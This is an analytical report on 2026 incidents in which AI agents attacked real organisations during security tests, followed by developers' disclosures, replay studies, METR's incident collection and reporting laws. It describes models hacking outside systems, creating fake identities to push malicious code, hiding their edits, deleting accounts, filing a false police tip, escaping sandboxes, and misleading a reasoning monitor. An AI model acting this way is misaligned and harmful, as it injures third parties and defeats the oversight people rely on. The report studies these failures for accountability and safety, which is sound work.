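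Five days later, on August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an *Incident Report* on a similar case. This time, agents had internet access by design rather than by mistake, and AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers. The report covers 122 runs of one security exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

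In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve it. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

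AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of July 28, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI was fortunate that the agent used Tor, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because of alert people rather than technical barriers.

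Its report is unusually direct about AISI's own part. Testers had not told the agents to avoid real people or limit their internet use. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". AISI acknowledged this management failure itself, whereas the Kemeny Commission had to identify the management failures at Three Mile Island.

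The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. However, AISI has no model to sell, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' activity had broken its terms of service.

AISI's incident weakened Anthropic's July explanation, because the same model had attacked outsiders without any misunderstanding about whether the internet was connected. But the incident did not prove that the model knew its targets were real. AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

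### Alignment failures added in August

On August 31, Anthropic attributed the intrusions to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues, in the same post that described its training errors and April freeze. One issue was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company called these findings preliminary and had not yet established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

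Anthropic was also more specific about its own failings. It said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. For most tests, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused development of most new features. But it had overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially outside ones.

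In the same post, Anthropic says that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" in the July cases. This is true in the narrow sense that the models never had to break out of Anthropic's own systems, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that it had neglected to supervise outside tests. The company also changed its description of the original mistake, from a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner" in July to a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment" by the end of August. Anthropic was becoming more critical of its models while sounding less involved in the network error.

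However, Anthropic's remedies covered its own testing as well as the partner's. Anthropic and outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise has a solution, state what is in scope, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access.

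Under one of the new rules, testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the network is misconfigured, but the old wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as fake.

### The intrusion that the first search missed

Anthropic published a much longer assessment on September 9 and added a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. In July it had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while assembling records for METR's investigation.

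The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognized that it could no longer complete the exercise and entered a command to end the task, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model looked for other ways to reach the target, then broke into a machine belonging to an unrelated party, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

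Anthropic's software therefore kept the model working on an impossible task after it had tried to stop. A working way to end the task might well have prevented the intrusion. But the model was still reckless, because it never questioned whether it had permission to attack the machines, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

A later experiment with the research model supports this. That model had also lost its target partway through, when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed the run with new instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. Two of the four intrusions might therefore not have happened if the models had had a reliable way to quit.

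### Testing what the models believed

In the September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had written. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

The main evidence came from replaying the transcripts. Staff cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed a clue, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought nothing was real, signs that the internet was real should have made it attack less.

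Staff replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its PyPI plan and added realistic details, such as genuine certificate information. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

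Anthropic also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognize a real system but did not do so while pursuing the flag.

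Staff paused the transcript at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It usually answered yes around the time it settled on its plan, but almost never did by the time it published the package. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise).

Mythos 5 seems to have kept going partly because it had already started. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when given three turns earlier.

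Opus 4.7, by contrast, had written plainly that the company was real, but it assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two thirds of replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read material and changed nothing. When the operator added a direct note, the model stopped acting against the company. These results support the part of the July explanation that blamed the prompt, since clear limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7.

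The September assessment also disclosed more damage from that intrusion. In one run, Opus 4.7 deleted a user account at the real company and downloaded users' chat histories. The July post had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database, but not the deletion.

Anthropic acknowledged several limits to this evidence. Claude models graded most of the results, and in longer replays a Claude model also simulated the outside systems. Starting a replay in the middle of an attack may make further attacks more likely. Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Staff sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

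The replays are good evidence that Mythos 5's stated belief did not control its actions. They are much weaker evidence that it knew it was attacking real people and lied about it, which Anthropic did not claim.

The distinction matters for monitoring because a model's rationalizations can also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the repeated claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong. It flagged about half when staff removed the reasoning.

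### The lucky stop and the newer models

In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its most recent model had stopped when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic also warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and later replays showed that the warning was justified. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had originally backed off, the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

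The model might have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. But if a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, it might never have stopped, and Anthropic did not know which case was closer to the truth. The model's decision depended partly on evidence, since it never stopped when staff replaced the real company's name with a fictional one.

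Anthropic then compared its models in a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. It counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

This was a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on most of the models before it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21 and 22 percent on the same test, and of the models before Mythos 5, only Opus 4.8, at 39 percent, did worse than the two newest models. Mythos 5 was an outlier, so comparing the newest models only with it exaggerates the progress. A second simulation, which tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox, gave better grounds for optimism. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15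 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful in the first simulation, it had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake.

AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the AISI incident on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found the unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar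 results in other companies' models, but the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether newer models did better because training improved them or because they recognized that they were being tested. Recognizing a test could affect the results in either direction, since a model may attack targets freely if it thinks they are fake, or behave unusually well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct.

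They agree that both the setting and the model contributed. AISI (2026) concluded that alignment failures contributed to its incident, but also that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### How Anthropic chose the final version of Mythos 5

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but in September it disclosed a decision that had probably made the model worse. It had trained one version with some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on those tasks only if it accepted failure. It had trained the other version without those tasks and penalized it for asking unnecessary questions.

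The version without the tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and the company expected customers to agree.

Later experiments convinced the company that this was a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks had an average score of 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic wrote that it "won't accept this sort of compromise" as it trains more powerful models.

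The decision resembles OpenAI's release of the flattering version of ChatGPT, when people's preference for a model outweighed a faint sign of trouble. Anthropic had an even fainter warning, a small drop in a test score. No public evidence suggests that a deadline or a competitor forced the choice. Still, a usable model is easier to sell, so the decision is evidence of mild commercial pressure. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding this evidence.

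### Which explanation cost Anthropic least

The July explanation was the least damaging to Anthropic, because a company can close a network connection in a day and an error in a partner's test environment is little evidence of a problem with the product. A model that finds reasons to disregard evidence of harm is more damaging, because the defect is in the product Anthropic sells.

When assigning blame, AI developers have the opposite of the usual incentive in nuclear power. Metropolitan Edison could protect its plant's reputation by blaming the control-room crew. An AI developer sells the model, which is in the crew's position, so it has a reason to blame the model's environment, its instructions or a contractor, and to say the model did its best. Readers who look only for companies that blame the model could therefore miss a self-serving account that excuses it.

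Anthropic also had a financial motive to give a reassuring explanation. Forkast News reported that it was aiming for a stock-market listing in October at a valuation of roughly $965 billion. But Anthropic published its correction, which was its harshest account, only weeks before the planned listing, and that counts against a cynical reading. It may have expected METR or AISI to reach similar conclusions, though neither was certain to find out how it had chosen between two versions of Mythos 5.

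Anthropic said it made the early error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It published six days after identifying the intrusions, which plausibly explains why it had not yet run the replay experiments, since those took weeks. But the short timeline does not explain why Anthropic stated the models' beliefs as fact instead of writing that it didn't know. AISI published its report seven days after its first alert and left open what the agents had understood.

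The first explanation also continued to appear after Anthropic withdrew it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, still said that the environment had lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it".

Anthropic also wrote in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks. This reassurance held up better, since Anthropic's September tests of those classifiers supported it. However, Anthropic noted in August that partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without the cybersecurity safeguards, so the classifiers would not have protected anyone if the model had misbehaved for one of them.

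### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its web tool.

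Anthropic described the effects as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions. It withheld the names of the organizations and gave less detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

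One of the forms was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the form as if it might have information about a murder. Its job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

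Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, two days before publishing its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reported that police were angry that they had heard nothing for months. The department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

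Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks a task instead of stopping. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely. Persistence describes a model that gets around a paywall well, but it fits the police tip poorly. Haiku 4.5 had been instructed to carry out tasks on random live web pages, some of which have forms that reach real people. Whoever designed that exercise was at least as responsible for the failure as the model, and retraining the model does not fix the design.

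Anthropic's judgement that the effects were minimal calls for some caution. In Philadelphia, a spam filter kept the tip from detectives, and Anthropic had no part in that. Anthropic did disclose its incidents even though it considered them minor, whereas TEPCO used the harmlessness of its cracks as a reason not to report them. But because the names are withheld, the public can check Anthropic's assessment only when an affected organization chooses to speak, as the Philadelphia police did.

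The tip also clarifies Anthropic's September statement that its wider search had found no cases of "similar or worse severity" beyond the four intrusions. The statement did not rule out less serious cases, and the tip was already more than seven weeks old by then.

### Time from event to disclosure

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August, about seven months later | By September 9 | September 9 |
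| Intrusions by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | From April | July 23–24, about three months after the earliest | July 27, though Anthropic was still trying to reach one organization on July 30 | July 30 |
| Attacks during AISI's test | July 25–28 | July 28, within three days | Before August 4 | August 4 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | More than two months later | October 7, after 81 days | October 9, after 83 days |

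Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a problem. Once staff identified the three intrusions in July, they notified those affected in three days and the public in six. The two organizations staff managed to reach had not noticed the attacks, so without Anthropic's search the public might never have learned of them.

The police tip seems to follow the same pattern. Citing TechCrunch, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company informed the police within about three weeks of finding out. That is slower than in July, and the tip would have needed correcting sooner if it had reached a detective.

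AISI caught its incident in days because an ordinary network alarm went off and someone looked at it immediately. Anthropic had no comparable alarm on Irregular's systems, and it began reading old transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's new live monitors should detect incidents during tests sooner, and in trials they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the intrusions. But Anthropic built them to detect sandbox escapes and unexpected internet access, not a model filling in a police form during an exercise with authorized internet access.

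## Forty-four incidents collected from four developers

Anthropic searched for intrusions by its models in July 2026 only because OpenAI had disclosed one. American nuclear plants depend less on such prompting, because they share near misses through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nearest private equivalent in AI is an information-sharing agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how members use the agreement.

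The nearest public equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The same four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. Its evidence included 44 incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

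### Where the incidents came from

The title of this collection might suggest that four companies opened their files, but they contributed very little from them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models the companies shared | 18 |
| A published OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Private reports from participating companies, without names | 2 |

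Twenty-four of the 44 incidents were already public, and METR found them by having an AI agent search published documents. Thirteen of Anthropic's 21 incidents concerned Claude Mythos Preview, seven concerned Claude Opus 4.7 and one concerned Claude Opus 4.6.

An incident qualified if an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and public cases with too little detail. It believed most of the public cases had happened during real use. METR chose its own 18 incidents from more than 100 solutions it had identified as cheating in its tests, keeping the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review, so the number does not measure how often the models cheat.

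METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes severity on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting past routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

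A Claude Opus 4.7 grader then scored each incident within its tier, considering how hard the same actions would have been for a human and how hard the deception would have been to discover. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so these scores deserve some caution, but METR published its rubric, prompts and scores for others to check.

In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an incident in which the agent did erase the evidence would have been much less likely to end up in the collection.

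These scales also measure conduct rather than danger. An agent that deliberately fakes a test result qualifies even if nobody could have been harmed, but one that nearly destroys a customer's data through an honest mistake does not. A nuclear near-miss record would include the second kind of incident and leave out the first.

### What companies could withhold

Any participant could leave the exercise without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that companies had removed "interesting pieces of color" without any note in the text.

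METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, which was an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR also wanted to preserve its relationships with them, so it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety.

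METR collected information about monitoring inside the companies, but its executive summary does not describe how each company logs misbehaviour by its internal agents, decides which cases are serious and investigates them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since listed investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Without knowing what staff write down, an outsider cannot tell whether METR received only two private reports because little happened, because the companies recorded little, or because they did not share the rest.

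METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught. At least one such incident, the intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6, had already happened in January, the month before METR's exercise began. Anthropic did not report it because it did not discover the intrusion until August.

### Why the totals cannot rank companies

Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks. At the first, agents seriously overstep their instructions 20 times, and staff search hard enough to find 80 percent of the cases, so the company reports 16. At the second, agents do so 100 times, but staff find only 5 percent of the cases, so the company reports five. The first company reports more than three times as many incidents even though its agents misbehave a fifth as often.

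To correct the totals, a reader would need to know how many tasks each company ran and what share of incidents its search could find. Companies can estimate that share by planting known cases and counting how many their monitors catch. Anthropic's detection rate for realistic reward hacks is one such estimate, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

METR gives no such figures for its 44 incidents. None of the 24 public cases came from Google or Meta, perhaps only because those companies had published fewer detailed descriptions of misbehaviour. Anthropic's large share is therefore better evidence of how much it writes about its models than of how badly they behave. Even the difference between 13 incidents for Mythos Preview and one for Opus 4.6 could reflect what Anthropic chose to describe in each system card.

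### Meta's disclosure in August

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Meta confirmed a similar incident, but only once journalists had the story. On August 5, it confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Mann reported for The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1. One of Mann's sources said it had also changed the company's internal systems.

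In a statement quoted by Willison, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor that had also run the tests in which Claude models attacked real companies. The mistake gave Meta's model internet access. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said the model then hacked an outside service through a security flaw, much as other companies' models had done in publicly disclosed cases. The model had been told to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

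Meta named neither the victim nor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, the model. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reported that "details are scarce". Comparison with other companies did little to fill in the details, because Anthropic's incidents ranged from a model that stopped after recognizing a real company to one that published malicious software. Irregular said the cause was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that there had been a sandbox escape or a sophisticated attack. Neither Meta nor Irregular publicly confirmed that the model had altered anything.

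Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for much of the missing information. She asked when Meta detected the break-in and told the victim, whether anyone watched the test live, whether the task had a solution, and who could approve running a model with weaker safeguards. She also asked whether any other Meta model had gained unauthorized access before and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. Meta had promised to issue a report after completing its investigation, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta has issued that report.

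*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May and reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. If those dates are right, the release came about two months after the break-in, and Meta probably didn't know about it yet. Developers run such tests to learn what a model might do before customers get it, so a result they don't see before release is much less useful.

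Meta's explanation went no further than the contractor, which is a form of operator blame. According to a source in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how the tests would run. If so, Meta shared responsibility for the mistake. But its statement was preliminary, and the promised report would be a fairer basis for judgment.

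The public learned about a different set of problems at Meta through employees' internal posts about Muse, a consumer agent that launched in September and had been downloaded more than 10 million times. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that the agent sent two bank balances to an employee who had never discussed banking with it. Another employee received a reminder about a message on the encrypted messaging service Signal. A colleague found that the agent had access to phone notifications by default on Android.

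Some staff feared that Muse was mixing up users' accounts. The posts do not prove this, since the agent had also invented information about purchases and may have invented the balances too. They do show Meta employees recording problems where colleagues could see them and help find the cause, which a near-miss system needs.

### Google's seven weeks

On August 6, Willison joked that Google's Gemini "really needs to catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies". According to Irregular, Google already knew that Gemini had done this three times.

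Google confirmed the intrusions on September 18. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google had published nothing when Irregular informed it in late July. According to 凤凰网科技's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's story, Google acknowledged the intrusions only after the newspaper contacted it. The summary says Irregular told Google in May, which would mean Google stayed silent for about four months. Irregular's own statement to Sabin, which is the better source for the date, gives late July.

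As in Meta's case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system, and it entered two others with credentials from a public repository. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the target as real and did no damage. Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, but it did not name the companies or the version of Gemini.

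Google argued that this was not misalignment, and compared Gemini to an ethical hacker who looks for flaws through a company's bug bounty program. Such hackers follow rules that the company has published, but these companies had not invited anyone. Gemini did stop, which counts in its favour. One of Anthropic's models also stopped, but it seldom did so as promptly when Anthropic replayed the same moment. Google has not reported a comparable experiment, so it is hard to know how reliably Gemini would stop.

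Google's reasoning also resembles TEPCO's view that harmless problems need not be reported. Google did more than TEPCO by notifying the victims, but this did not let other developers or the public check whether the event was as minor as Google believed.

Irregular later confirmed that the breaches in its tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from one issue. Constantin argues that the breaches are therefore more about managing a supplier than about four companies losing control of their models. The shared fault explains how the models got online, but not why some of them stopped when they reached a real company while others carried on. A joint account in July could have let researchers compare the models' behaviour under similar conditions. Instead, the public received separate announcements over seven weeks.

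### Who searched and who published

| Developer | How it learned of its first case | Searched its own records? | First public account | Who made the incident public first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investigated an attack on its own systems | Yes | July 21 | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Anthropic | Searched its test runs | Yes | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta | Apparently from Irregular | Not known | August 5 | The Information |
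| Google | From Irregular | Not known | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |

Until a company announces an incident, outsiders cannot tell whether it has had none, has not searched, or has found one and not published it. Anthropic did not disclose the January intrusion because it had failed to search for it, and the evidence sat in its records for seven months. Google was silent in August because it had decided not to publish. A company that wants credit for having no incidents would need to describe a search that found nothing, including how many runs it covered and how staff checked that it worked. Some doubt would remain even then, because a search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did.

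How a company classifies an event also affects whether it publishes, because there is no agreed rule for disclosure. OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company said it had treated this as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. Google justified its own delay by saying that its incidents were *not* misalignment.

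SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the omission and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, later told The Wall Street Journal that a finding could be worth sharing even if it had caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern, according to 凤凰网科技. Under that standard, Google would have published in July or August.

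It is unclear whether xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or the leading Chinese developers searched their records after July, or what they have said about it. METR did not name any of them as participants, and Irregular has confirmed its fault only in tests for the four companies in the table. This does not show that the other developers hid incidents or that they had none.

The case for selective reporting is strongest against Google, which knew about three intrusions but did not disclose them for about seven weeks while its competitors published theirs. Meta's delay was at most about two weeks by Irregular's account, which ordinary checking could explain, and it may have been preparing a statement when The Information published. The statement's lack of detail is a greater concern than the delay, especially if Meta never releases its report. METR's collection is weaker evidence of selective reporting,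 because although two private reports from four large companies is suspiciously few, poor record-keeping would produce the same result as concealment.

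## What reporting laws require and what they leave out

After the break-ins of July 2026, each developer decided for itself which incidents to publish and when. Laws in California, New York and the European Union limit that choice by requiring reports to governments. But the two American laws focus on catastrophes, and most of the incidents of 2026 fall below their thresholds.

### California and New York

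The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers and have extra duties. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

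- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

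A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Only the definition about deception can cover a near miss, because the other three require actual harm.

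Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same four definitions and 24-hour rule as California's law. The ordinary deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the deadline as one of the law's marked departures from California's.

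New York's deadline also runs from a different point. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered odd behaviour but not yet an incident. New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the company knows enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay its deadline by putting off a decision, which is possible under Anthropic's own 30-day rule for risk reports.

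Both states require the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Neither law requires the company to explain the cause, identify who received earlier warnings, or describe what it will change. New York's new office may add requirements, including for information after an incident, so it could eventually require something closer to a post-mortem.

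### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirement.

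The code's deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger these deadlines.

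Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root-cause analysis and any related patterns the company has detected, such as data on near misses. Companies therefore report near misses under the European system only as background to a worse incident, but an investigator would at least learn about the near misses that preceded it.

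### Requirements for outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

Federal deadlines come sooner but come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

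An auditor with enough access could compare a company's internal incident log with what the company reported. This would be the best available test for selective reporting, but it is unclear whether Illinois or the White House will require it.

### Confidentiality and penalties

The public will see few of these reports. California and New York both exempt them from public records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. California's legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a sound reason to withhold details of a security flaw that is still open, but a weaker one for withholding the report for years after the company has fixed the flaw.

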